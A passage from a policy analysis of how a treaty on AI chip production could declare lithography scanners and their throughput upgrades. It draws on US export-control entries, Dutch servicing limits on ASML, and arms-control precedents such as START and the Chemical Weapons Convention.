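| 3B001.f.1 | 193 nm or longer | 45 nm or less | 1.50 nm or less |
| 3B993.f.1 | 193 nm or longer | 45 nm or less | More than 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm |

The first row includes every EUV scanner. For the others, the bureau calculates the finest feature from the usual resolution formula, with k₁ set at 0.25. A dry scanner, which sends 193-nanometre light through air, can't have a numerical aperture above 1, so its result can't be lower than 48 nanometres. The 45-nanometre test therefore excludes dry scanners and leaves immersion scanners, which the overlay test divides into two groups.

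The bureau's introduction to the rule describes the upgrade control as covering DUV scanners, but the entry refers to all of 3B001.f.1, including EUV scanners. The difference matters little for China, which has not been able to buy EUV scanners.

None of these tests involves speed, so a register that used these categories would not show the throughput gained by replacing an old model with a new one. Under the controls, wafers per hour matter only when someone supplies the means to speed up a scanner.

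### Software, know-how and licence keys

Two companion entries repeat the 1 percent test in almost the same words, 3D993.d for software and 3E993.b for "technology", which in export law means technical information. A supplier that emailed a fab instructions for running its stages faster might therefore need a licence even if it sent no parts or programs.

Licence keys are harder to classify. Under section 734.19(b) of the regulations, a key that lets a customer use a product needs the same authorisation as the product. A licence to export the product normally covers its key. If the government imposes a licence requirement after the sale, for example by blacklisting the buyer, the supplier needs permission to send any further keys, including renewals.

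A note to that section excludes keys that "unlock dormant functionality", meaning extra features in a product that the customer can already use. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that its existing policies for such keys vary by type of product and that it did not intend to change them. It invited comments on how the two kinds of key should relate.

This exclusion matters because ASML says it delivers most upgrades with a software switch and some checks. If a scanner left the factory able to run at 230 wafers per hour but limited to 220, a key that removed the limit would unlock a dormant function, so the new section would not automatically treat the key the same as the scanner.

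The note adds that a new feature can change a product's classification. A key that reduced a scanner's overlay error from 1.6 to 1.4 nanometres, for example, could move it from 3B993.f.1 to the more strictly controlled 3B001.f.1. A key that only made the scanner faster would not change its category.

The 1 percent test in 3D993.d might still cover the speed key, because the entry includes any software designed to raise throughput, but it is unclear whether a key counts as software. A file that changes how the stages move clearly counts, but a short code that turns on a mode already in the machine may not, since the supplier could argue that it exported the software years earlier with the scanner. A treaty could avoid this argument by defining an upgrade as a change in the speed the machine can reach, whatever the supplier sends to make that change.

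### What ASML may do to scanners in China

The US rule also covers some foreign-made equipment that contains or depends on American technology, but it largely exempts shipments from listed allied countries with their own controls. A supplier based in one of those countries can still need a US licence to transfer a throughput upgrade within China to a designated chipmaker. Moving an upgrade kit from a local warehouse to a fab doesn't count as a transfer if the supplier had imported it for that fab.

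ASML's work in China therefore depends heavily on Dutch law. The Netherlands has barred sales to China of EUV scanners since 2019 and of the best immersion machines since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At the start of 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly withdrawn a licence for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners. That September, ASML (2024) announced that the older NXT:1970i and 1980i would also need Dutch licences, as the NXT:2000i and later immersion models already did.

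Work on installed machines also needs permission. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China. The foreign ministry's account in September was milder. According to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China Dutch government says*, ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for any controlled machine, even one sold before the controls began, but the ministry indicated that it was not planning further limits on servicing.

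Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), a news report on retrofits by Chinese fabs, gives the most specific public description of the limit. According to the report, ASML may maintain existing machines in China, but it may not improve their overlay or raise their throughput by more than 1 percent. The figure matches the US entry, but that entry has no equivalent test for overlay improvements, so the overlay limit probably comes from another rule or from the terms of ASML's licences. ASML responded that it doesn't support upgrades that improve performance beyond what the law permits.

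If ASML keeps to this limit, drift will differ from country to country. A controlled scanner in China should stay close to the speed it had when the limit took effect, unless its owner speeds it up without ASML's help. The same model in Taiwan or South Korea can receive every upgrade package ASML sells. Applying one worldwide rate of upgrading would therefore overstate the growth of capacity in China and understate it elsewhere.

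### Proposals to end servicing

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would replace the 1 percent limit with something much closer to a ban. Senators introduced their version in April 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese fabs would need a US licence, which officials would normally refuse. The United States would first have 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, to persuade its allies to adopt similar controls. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of sales are at risk.

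In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The government has not persuaded Congress so far. In early December, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

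Under a near-total ban on servicing, officials would rarely have to tell a repair from an upgrade. They would also lose a source of information, because ASML's engineers are the outsiders most likely to know what is inside a scanner in China. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects maintenance to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take scanners apart to study them. That is one person's forecast, but someone would have to maintain the machines, and a Chinese company would have little reason to obey a US limit on their speed.

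*The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for export controls based on what a machine can do. They say current rules depend too much on who the buyer is and what chips it claims to make. They would set thresholds for measurable properties such as aperture, overlay and wavelength, refuse exports to China of machines above those thresholds by default, and stop ASML from servicing any machine above them.

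The US categories already use thresholds of this kind, so the larger change would be to apply them to every buyer in the country. If servicing controls applied to the machine instead of its owner, they would also still cover a scanner after its sale to a company that isn't blacklisted. A declaration would likewise need to cover specific machines instead of their owners to track scanners from one fab to another.

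Fedasiuk and Torres don't include throughput among their example properties. That makes sense for their purpose, since a slow scanner can print the same chip as a fast one. But their estimate of China's capacity depends on throughput. They estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, mostly of a type that prints 275 to 330 wafers per hour. They put the maximum for each at 2.4 million passes a year, which corresponds to 275 wafers per hour. At 330, the maximum would be 2.9 million, and the difference across 90 scanners equals the output of 18 more scanners running at 275.

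### From a licence to a declaration

The US entries define a speed upgrade in one sentence and apply almost the same words to parts, software and know-how. Treaty drafters could use that sentence if they added a baseline, a dose and a field count, and they could choose a different percentage for reporting. They could also drop the test of purpose. Licensing officers need that test because they decide before the sale, when they can judge only what a part is meant to do, but a state that declares its scanners afterwards can report how fast they run.

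The duties would have to fall on different people, because export law binds whoever sends or transfers the goods. A fab that speeds up a scanner with purely domestic parts and software needs no export licence. The US controls also concentrate on China and a few other destinations, so they would provide little information about upgrades in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, where many of the fastest scanners are used.

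Even when a supplier needs a licence, the licence shows only that a government allowed the upgrade. The supplier may never have installed it, or may have installed it on a different machine. Exporters generally keep records for five years, but scanners can run for much longer.

Suppliers must resolve some doubts about a machine's history before they service or upgrade it. In its guidance on suspicious orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns them about machines whose licence history is unclear and machines that a third party has altered for more advanced work. But the check happens only when an owner asks a supplier for help, so an owner who wants to hide a machine's history can avoid it by going elsewhere.

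The same rule does require some regular reporting from suppliers that use a new licence exception for certain restricted fabs. They must notify the bureau before shipping equipment, report its installation and confirm every year how the fab is using it. The bureau expected 306 of each kind of report a year and estimated that each would take five minutes. Including the machine's current speed and software version in the annual report would probably add only a few minutes.

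## How arms-control treaties record types and modifications

Arms-control treaties require the state that owns the equipment to report upgrades, as a declaration of scanners would, whereas export law requires the supplier to report them. Treaty drafters also had to deal with items that could change after the first count. An army can fit more warheads to a missile, a chemical company can improve its process, and a country can replace its centrifuges with a faster model.

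### How much a missile must change to become a new type

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. A database attached to the treaty listed missiles by type, with their warhead numbers, dimensions, launch weight and throw-weight (roughly the payload a missile can carry). New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 700 missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads, and required a unique identifier for every missile and bomber. Under both treaties, the governments exchanged the full database every six months and normally had five days to report any change between exchanges.

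A missile was a new type only if it differed from every type already declared in at least one of these ways:

| Difference | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Type of propellant | Any | Any |
| Length of the missile without its front section | At least 10% | More than 3% |
| Length of the first stage | At least 10% | More than 3% |
| Diameter of the first stage | At least 5% | More than 3% |
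| Launch weight | At least 10% | No test |
| Throw-weight | At least 21% more, with a 5% change in first-stage length | No test |

According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, START I's negotiators deliberately set high thresholds so that a state would need serious engineering work and flight tests before it could claim a new type. A state might want to claim one because START I barred it from raising the number of warheads counted for an existing type, while a new type received its own number. Russia treated its RS-24, which carries several warheads, as a new type, but US intelligence calls it the SS-27 Mod 2, a version of an older missile that carried one warhead.

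New START's 3 percent threshold comes from the measurement tolerance used in inspections. According to the treaty commentary published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, inspectors accepted a missile as matching its declaration if their measurements came within 3 percent of the declared dimensions. A lower threshold would have created types that inspectors could not reliably tell apart. By the same reasoning, the 1 percent test in US export law would suit a declaration only if inspectors could measure a scanner's speed to within 1 percent.

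Both treaties also fixed the baseline for measuring changes, which the US export entry leaves open. If engineers lengthened a missile by 2 percent and later by another 2 percent, neither step alone would pass New START's threshold, but the final missile would count as new because it would be 4.04 percent longer than the declared type.

A state could declare a missile with a smaller modification a "variant" if the other side could distinguish it from others of its type. If the functional difference was inside the missile, the owner had to add an external one. But declaring a variant was optional, and every numerical test for a new type under New START concerned size. An owner could therefore improve a missile's engine and keep the same type name, as long as the missile's length and diameter stayed the same.

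START I included performance tests, but even with a detailed protocol, its two parties could disagree about how to calculate a missile's performance. The Soviet Union calculated the throw-weight of its SS-N-23 missile using the method for missiles with a separate mechanism for releasing warheads. The United States believed that the missile's final stage released them, which called for a different method. In July 1991 the United States accepted the Soviet figure for that missile but reserved the right to contest the figure for any later missile or modification of similar design.

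### START I's fixed warhead numbers

START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type, so the parties didn't have to establish how many each missile carried on a given day. The rule is in Article III, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. If the database listed a type with ten warheads, each deployed missile of that type counted as ten, even if it carried six. Article V barred the parties from testing or deploying that type with more than ten. An inspector who knew the type and number of missiles could therefore calculate an upper limit on their warheads.

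For a new type, the number was the most reentry vehicles its owner had released in a single flight test. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects one warhead on its way down. The count also included release manoeuvres the missile performed without releasing a vehicle, so a state couldn't rehearse ten releases and claim it had tested only three.

Most new types also had a minimum:

**minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down**

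Suppose a state tested a missile that could carry 3,000 kilograms, but put only one 250-kilogram vehicle on it. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,200 kilograms, enough for 4.8 such vehicles, so the missile would count as at least four warheads. Under this rule, the count included capacity that the state had built but not yet used. A scanner whose software limits it to less than its full speed also has unused capacity.

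START I made it much harder to lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile than to report a higher capability. Each side could subtract at most 1,250 warheads from its attributed total, and only from a few missile types. For most of these types, a side that removed more than two warheads per missile had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one, because it could otherwise have put the warheads back quickly.

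The treaty had similar rules for bombers. A bomber newly equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as a cruise-missile carrier as soon as it left the workshop. If the owner converted a bomber so that it could no longer serve as one, it stayed in the count until the other side had inspected it or let a 20-day inspection period pass. If one bomber of a type carried the cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as carriers unless visible differences set them apart, so the owner had to show which aircraft lacked the modification.

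A treaty can also deliberately count fewer weapons than a bomber can carry. START I counted ten warheads for each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles, up to 150 aircraft, although a B-52 can carry 20. It counted eight for each Soviet bomber, up to 180 aircraft. Each additional bomber on either side counted as the number of missiles it was actually equipped to carry.

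New START dropped attribution for missiles and instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on them, under Article III as reproduced in Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. It also counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile, whereas START I had treated even empty launchers as loaded, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a US State Department fact sheet. These rules made the total more accurate, but they depended on frequent updates and on inspectors who could look at individual missiles.

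New START counted each bomber as one warhead, a less realistic rule than START I's. *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical essay from New Paradigms Forum, argues that because of this rule the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. It puts the American nuclear bomber force at the time at 44 B-52s and 16 B-2s. The B-52s counted as 44 warheads under New START, but would have counted as 440 under START I if all were equipped for cruise missiles, and could have carried 880. Attributed values simplify counting, but negotiators can choose one that differs from actual capacity by a factor of 20, as with the B-52s.

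New START's record-keeping broke down before its limits expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In September 2025 Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond. Accepting the proposal would not have restored inspections or the regular exchange of data.

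### Chemical plants and tested capacity

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with equipment that makes things, so it is closer to the problem of counting scanners. The OPCW, the international body that oversees the convention, publishes its definition of production capacity, which is the amount of a specific chemical that a plant could make in a year with the process it actually uses or, if it is not yet running, the process its operator plans to use.

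This capacity equals the plant's "nameplate capacity". In industry, that term ordinarily means the figure the manufacturer gives, but the convention requires the figure to come from one or more test runs with the plant set up for maximum output. If no such figure exists, the operator declares the design capacity, which is the same output calculated theoretically.

Under the definition, a plant has to declare its full annual capacity even if it ran for only three months last year. The definition also ties the capacity figure to a particular chemical and process, because the same vessels may produce different amounts of different products. A scanner's rated speed likewise has to specify a dose and a field count.

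But the definition doesn't specify when the operator should repeat a test run. If engineers remove a bottleneck without changing the basic process, the old result may understate the plant's capacity. An operator could also choose poor conditions for the test, although a deliberately slow run would breach the words "optimized for maximum quantity".

The convention sorts chemicals into numbered lists called schedules, which determine what a member state must declare. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some industrial uses but could also serve as weapons or ingredients for them. For these, the OPCW's text of the convention requires states to declare each plant's capacity for each declared chemical. The requirement applies once a plant site makes, processes or uses more than a set amount a year, from 1 kilogram for the most sensitive chemicals to 1 tonne for others.

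States declare past activity within 90 days of the end of the year and planned activity at least 60 days before the next year begins. They must report any activity a plant adds after that at least five days before it starts. These yearly declarations include capacity, so a state can't legally leave an outdated figure in place for years. It is less clear whether the five-day rule covers an improvement that raises a plant's capacity without yet changing its planned production.

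Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, have stricter rules. A state may make them for research, medical or protective purposes, mainly at a single small facility. It must give the OPCW a detailed technical description of that facility, including diagrams and an inventory of equipment, and must report planned changes at least 180 days in advance. Its annual declaration lists any changes made during the year.

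The convention also limits the equipment. No reaction vessel at the small facility may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the operator may not set up the production lines to run continuously. An inspector can check the size of a vessel without knowing much about the chemistry. But a faster reaction would allow more batches in the same vessels, just as a faster scanner exposes more wafers. The convention therefore also limits each state's total stock of these chemicals for permitted purposes to 1 tonne, and requires a declaration of the quantities made.

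Inspectors check these declarations at the plants. According to UK government guidance (2016), the basic aim of an OPCW inspection is to verify that the declaration is accurate and the site's activities are lawful. The guidance adds that the convention also covers plants that make many unlisted organic chemicals, because such versatile plants could make something more dangerous.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's best-known failures involve concealment. After Syria joined in 2013, OPCW experts repeatedly found gaps in its declaration, including undeclared activities at sites linked to weapons. A search for undeclared activities would not reveal gradual changes in a declared plant's capacity.

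### Nuclear plants and the timing of notice

States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under these safeguards, they give the agency "design information" about each nuclear facility, including its purpose, layout, nominal capacity and how nuclear material moves through it. Inspectors then visit to check the building and equipment against the description.

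The standard agreement also requires a state to report modifications relevant to safeguards early enough for the agency to adjust its monitoring. It sets no percentage threshold for relevance. A new wall could be relevant if it blocked a camera's view, while a more efficient pump might not be.

The IAEA and some states have disagreed for years about how early states must provide design information. Under the original Code 3.1, a rule in the detailed arrangements attached to safeguards agreements, a state had to provide this information for a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first entered it. Construction could be almost finished by then. The IAEA changed the rule in the early 1990s, after inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. States must now inform the agency as soon as they decide to build or modify a facility, and update the information as the design develops.

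Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would return to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not make such a change alone. When Iran disclosed its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, whether the notice was late depended on which rule applied. Iran could argue that the notice was on time because no nuclear material had entered the plant, while the agency held that Iran should have reported its decision to build.

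The dispute continued in 2026, when a resolution text for the IAEA board again stressed that Iran is legally obliged to apply modified Code 3.1 (IAEA, 2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before Israeli and American attacks in June 2025. The agency cancelled its visit to verify the plant's design that month. It asked for access again in February 2026, just after Iran had told it that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it was operating. Inspectors knew of the plant from Iran's early notice but could not check its design without access.

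Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers shows why a limit on the number of machines must also specify their model. The deal limited Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. Common estimates put an IR-1's annual output at a little under one separative work unit and the later IR-2m's at about four. If the deal had limited only the number of centrifuges, Iran could have raised the plant's capacity from about 5,000 units a year to about 20,000 by replacing the IR-1s with IR-2ms.

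The UN Security Council asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted, and to report any reasonable grounds for concern at any time, not only in its regular updates (resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later installed large numbers of more powerful centrifuges.

### Lists of tanks and aircraft

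The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. A protocol listed the existing types in each category by name. Members supplied photographs and technical data to help inspectors recognise each type, and exchanged information every year on how many weapons they held and where.

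Every model and version of a listed type counted as that type, so a modified tank still counted toward the limit even if its maker gave it a new designation. Members could update the lists through a joint consultative group without amending the treaty. Ratifying an amendment in every parliament could have taken years, and the lists would have gone out of date in the meantime.

The treaty's limits had the same weakness as a simple count of scanners. The lists recorded which types a state had, but the limits counted a T-55, a Soviet tank from the 1950s, the same as a much more capable T-80. A state could replace a T-55 with a T-80 without changing its total.

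Some vehicles looked almost the same but had different uses. Armoured personnel carriers counted towards the limits, for example, but their manufacturers also built command posts and other special vehicles on the same chassis. The treaty called these "look-alikes" and left them out of the limits if they had no large gun and could not carry an infantry squad. Members had to list them separately, and inspectors could look inside to check, because a photograph of the exterior would not show the difference.

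Political disputes damaged the CFE treaty more than its definitions did. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* had already described the treaty as abandoned earlier in 2023.

### Where the comparison with scanners fails

Inspectors can measure a missile's length and diameter, and changing either usually requires a new design, but a scanner upgrade may leave every outside dimension the same. A rule modelled on New START's size tests would therefore miss an upgrade like the NXE:3800E's increase to 230 wafers per hour, or even a much larger increase in throughput.

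Software upgrades rarely make missile counts go out of date. A better guidance program can improve a missile's accuracy, which the START treaties did not limit, but it can't add a warhead. To carry more warheads, a missile needs physical changes that an inspector has some chance of finding.

States also have to test missiles in the open. START I generally banned the encryption of telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, so that the other side could study the missile's performance from a distance. A fab, however, tests a faster scanner indoors, where satellites can't see the result.

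The chemical and nuclear precedents are closer to chipmaking because they also involve production that outsiders can't see, but their equipment often changes more slowly. A chemical company may have to replace a reactor or redesign a process to raise output by 5 percent, and an IR-1 centrifuge can't quickly be turned into an IR-2m. A notice period of 180 days is reasonable for rebuilding a chemical plant, but it could delay a scanner upgrade that needs only a short shutdown by far longer than the work itself takes.

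## Which form of declaration keeps the estimate current

A state could declare its scanners in at least five ways. Each gives analysts a different starting point for estimating capacity.

| Form | What the state reports | How analysts estimate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Bare count | The number of scanners | Multiply it by an assumed average speed |
| Model count | The number of each model | Multiply each number by the model's speed at launch |
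| Attributed count | The number of each model | Multiply each number by the speed of the fastest configuration available for that model |
| Machine history | Each scanner's configuration, speed and past upgrades | Add up the speeds |
| Pass count | The number of wafer passes completed | They learn past output, which is at most a lower limit on capacity |

Proposals for AI agreements rarely choose between these forms of declaration. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check that fabs "have the manufacturing capacity claimed", using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. But inspectors can only check a claimed capacity if a state has declared one, and a count of tools doesn't include it.

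### One hundred scanners, counted five ways

Suppose a state owns 100 low-NA EUV scanners. At the start, 60 are NXE:3600Ds and 40 are NXE:3800Es that still run at 195 wafers per hour, the launch speed Tom's Hardware reported. Later, all the 3800Es receive both upgrades and run at 230, and the state's fabs replace 20 of the 3600Ds with NXE:3800Fs, which ASML specifies at 260.

| Model | At the start | Later |
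|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 60 × 160 = 9,600 wph | 40 × 160 = 6,400 wph |
| NXE:3800E | 40 × 195 = 7,800 wph | 40 × 230 = 9,200 wph |
| NXE:3800F | none | 20 × 260 = 5,200 wph |
| All 100 machines | 17,400 wph | 20,800 wph |

The state still has 100 scanners, but their capacity has grown by 19.5 percent, as much as if it had added 19.5 machines of the original average speed. Replacements supplied 2,000 of the extra 3,400 wafers per hour, and upgrades supplied the other 1,400.

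The next table shows what analysts would conclude from each form of declaration. It also covers a second case, in which the state upgraded only half of its 3800Es and its true capacity is 20,100.

| Form | Estimate if all 3800Es are upgraded | Error | Estimate if half are upgraded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count, at the original average speed | 17,400 | −16.3% | 17,400 | −13.4% |
| Model count, at launch speeds | 19,400 | −6.7% | 19,400 | −3.5% |
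| Attributed count | 20,800 | 0 | 20,800 | +3.5% |
| Machine history | 20,800 | 0 | 20,100 | 0 |
| Pass count | none | | none | |

The bare count's error is 16.3 percent and not 19.5 because the table measures it against the true capacity instead of the old estimate.

Analysts with a list of the models in a fleet can calculate a lower limit on its throughput from launch speeds and an upper limit from the fastest configurations. For this fleet the limits are 19,400 and 20,800 wafers per hour. An analyst who knew only that the state had 100 machines of these three models would have to allow for anything from 16,000, if all were 3600Ds, to 26,000, if all were 3800Fs. Listing each machine's model therefore narrows the range from 10,000 wafers per hour to 1,400, and a full machine history could remove at most the remaining 1,400.

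This result depends on the 3600Ds staying at 160 wafers per hour, which may be too optimistic. ASML says it has upgrades for every version of its low-NA scanners, and Maas and colleagues reported a 3600D running at 185 with a better collector mirror. If ASML sold that improvement to every owner, the 40 remaining 3600Ds could add another 1,000 wafers per hour. The upper limit would then be 21,800, and an attributed count that still used 160 for the 3600D could be 4.6 percent too low.

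Older models have the same problem. The roadmap in Maas and colleagues' slides shows productivity packages that raise earlier EUV scanners to 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour, compared with 112 for a basic NXE:3400B and 135 for a basic 3400C. An old scanner with the fastest package would be as fast as a new 3600D.

### How the error grows between declarations

Analysts who know the current number of machines but use an old average speed will be wrong by this proportion:

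**drift = (average speed now ÷ average speed when last recorded) − 1**

For the invented fleet, the average rose from 174 to 208 wafers per hour, which gives 19.5 percent. If the number of machines stays the same, the rise in the average has two parts:

**rise in average speed = (share upgraded × gain per upgrade) + (share replaced × gain per replacement)**

Forty percent of the machines gained 35 wafers per hour and 20 percent gained 100, which raised the average by 34 wafers per hour (14 from the first group and 20 from the second). Replacing one 3600D with a 3800F adds almost as much throughput as fully upgrading three 3800Es.

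If the average speed grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, drift after *T* years is:

**drift = (1 + g)^T − 1**

The invented fleet could plausibly change this much in three years. ASML finished most of the first round of 3800E upgrades in mid-2025 and expects full volume of the 3800F in 2028. Growth of 19.5 percent over three years is 6.1 percent a year, which gives the following drift:

| Time since anyone recorded the speeds | Drift |
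|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.5% |
| 6 months | 3.0% |
| 1 year | 6.1% |
| 2 years | 12.6% |
| 3 years | 19.5% |
| 5 years | 34.6% |

The time allowed for submission adds to the interval. If states have 90 days after the end of each year to submit their figures, the newest speeds on file can be 15 months old, and drift can reach 7.7 percent.

More frequent declarations reduce drift only if they contain new information about speed. A state could submit a bare count every week for three years, and analysts would still be using the original average of 174 wafers per hour. A count by model is more useful because each new declaration shows which machines the state has replaced. But if analysts keep using launch speeds, they will miss the 1,400 wafers per hour that came from upgrades, however often the state updates its count.

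Speeds also tend to rise in steps. Upgrading all 40 of the 3800Es from 195 to 230 wafers per hour would add 8 percent to the original fleet's capacity, and a state could do this in much less than a year if the work were mostly software. A yearly declaration could therefore be off by as much as the largest increase a state could make in one year, which may be well above the average yearly increase.

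Growth rates are hard to predict, even for ASML, so adding an assumed rate to a bare count is an unreliable substitute for this record-keeping. In 2023, slides by Maas and colleagues gave a plan to ship 90 low-NA machines a year by 2025–2026. ASML shipped 44 in 2025 and expected to ship about 65 in 2026.

### The case for counting and nothing more

An inspector can make a bare count of scanners just by walking through a fab, without opening a machine or asking about its software, and the count reveals almost nothing about how the fab works. Governments would have to settle only a few questions about what to include, such as whether to count scanners that are still in crates or that belong to research laboratories.

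More detail also makes clerical mistakes a bigger problem. Suppose each of the 100 machines had an entry with ten fields, and clerks filled in 1 percent of the fields wrongly. Inspectors would find ten innocent discrepancies and have to investigate each one, because a deliberately false entry can look the same as a careless one. If relations between the parties were already bad, the harm from these errors could outweigh the benefit of the extra detail.

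If a state stopped cooperating, outsiders could still roughly check a count, because ASML publishes how many EUV scanners it sells, but they couldn't check how the scanners are configured. Nigel van Putten, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told ASML's managers on their July call that he lacked information about how customers' machines are currently configured, according to StatementDog's transcript. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, replied that demand for upgrades was strong but gave no breakdown. So even analysts who follow the company can't tell how many of its scanners have which upgrades.

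Defenders of a bare count can also point out that other uncertainties are larger than speed. If analysts have to guess how busy the scanners are and how many passes each wafer needs, a 16 percent error in speed may seem hardly worth correcting.

But these other uncertainties matter less when analysts compare two states or follow one state over time. Two states with 100 scanners each would look equal in a bare count even if one had only 3600Ds and the other only 3800Fs, which would give the second state 62.5 percent more capacity. A limit on the bare count might prevent arguments during inspections but cause a longer one during negotiations, because states with older machines would know they had less capacity and ask for a higher limit.

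Adding model names is a small burden by comparison, because the owner knows them, ASML can confirm them, and they are much less sensitive than software settings. A count alone is enough for an agreement meant only to track where the machines are, but an agreement that limits capacity should at least require the models.

### Crediting every machine with its best configuration

An attributed count needs no more information from the state than a model count does, but analysts use a different table of speeds. They count every 3800E at 230 wafers per hour instead of 195, including those whose owners never bought an upgrade.

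Rating every 3800E at 230 wafers per hour overstates the fleet's capacity by 3.5 percent if the owner has upgraded only half of them. Whether that is a problem depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the other half need only new software to reach 230, the owner could add the other 700 wafers per hour soon after deciding to. A machine history would list those scanners at 195 until the day of the upgrade. Monitors who worry about a sudden build-up should probably prefer the higher figure, unless they are confident that ASML would refuse to supply the upgrade in a crisis.

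An attributed count also removes the reason to hide an upgrade, because the upgrade counts against the owner's allowance whether or not the owner buys it. For the same reason, it encourages owners to buy every upgrade on offer. With a machine history, an owner close to its limit would instead have to choose between a faster scanner and an additional one.

Drafters would have to define "available", which could mean that ASML has tested a configuration in its factory, offered it to one customer or put it on general sale. Export controls complicate this, since a Chinese fab may own an immersion scanner of a model that ASML can legally upgrade in Taiwan but not in China. A single worldwide value would include a speed increase that the Chinese fab can't buy from ASML. Separate values for each country would be more accurate, but states would argue about how well a fab could upgrade a scanner without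 ASML's help.

New products would also change the totals. If ASML started selling a package that brought the 3800E up to the 3800F's 260 wafers per hour, the fleet's attributed capacity would rise from 20,800 to 22,000 on the day of release, before any machine had been upgraded. A state with a limit of 21,000 would then be over it because of ASML's decision. Delaying the new value by, say, a year would give the state time to adjust, but its real capacity could exceed its attributed capacity during that year.

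These jumps could be larger for some machines. Maas and colleagues' roadmap included a planned upgrade of the high-NA EXE:5000 from 150 to 190 wafers per hour, a gain of 27 percent if both figures assume the same dose. An attributed count could badly overstate the capacity of a fleet of these scanners if most owners did not upgrade.

The table would need updating even when model names stayed the same. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that the company would raise the specified speed of its main immersion scanners to 330 wafers per hour in 2027, according to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*. If ASML did so without renaming them, a treaty body that watched only for new names would miss the change. The treaty body would need ASML and other suppliers to report every new speed.

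*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave this sort of detail outside the main text. It describes its numerical thresholds as guesses that need more study, and notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate arrangements between each country and the IAEA. A table of scanner speeds would fit well in an annex that a technical committee could revise.

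The committee could also let owners claim a lower value for particular machines, much as START I let a state show which of its bombers could not carry cruise missiles. The owner of 20 unimproved 3800Es could submit records for those 20, accept an inspection and free up 700 wafers per hour under its limit, enough to add two 3800Fs. An owner far below its limit would have no reason to do this. Owners would then declare most machines by model name alone, and the more intrusive checks would apply to owners who benefited from them.

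### What a machine history would contain

A complete entry for one of the invented fleet's 3800Es might look like this. The serial number, software version and dates are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Serial number | 38E-0417 |
| Model | NXE:3800E |
| Modules that affect speed | 500-watt light source; original stages and wafer handler |
| Software version | 4.2 |
| Enabled options | Full-specification upgrade; PEP-E |
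| Rated throughput | 230 wph at 30 mJ/cm², 96 full fields, clean collector |
| Dated changes | 16 September 2024: installed at 195 wph |
| | 2 June 2025: upgraded to 220 wph |
| | 11 May 2026: upgraded to 230 wph with PEP-E |

Maas and colleagues give the dose, field count and clean collector as the conditions for the 3800E's specification. Every 3800E entry would have to use the same conditions.

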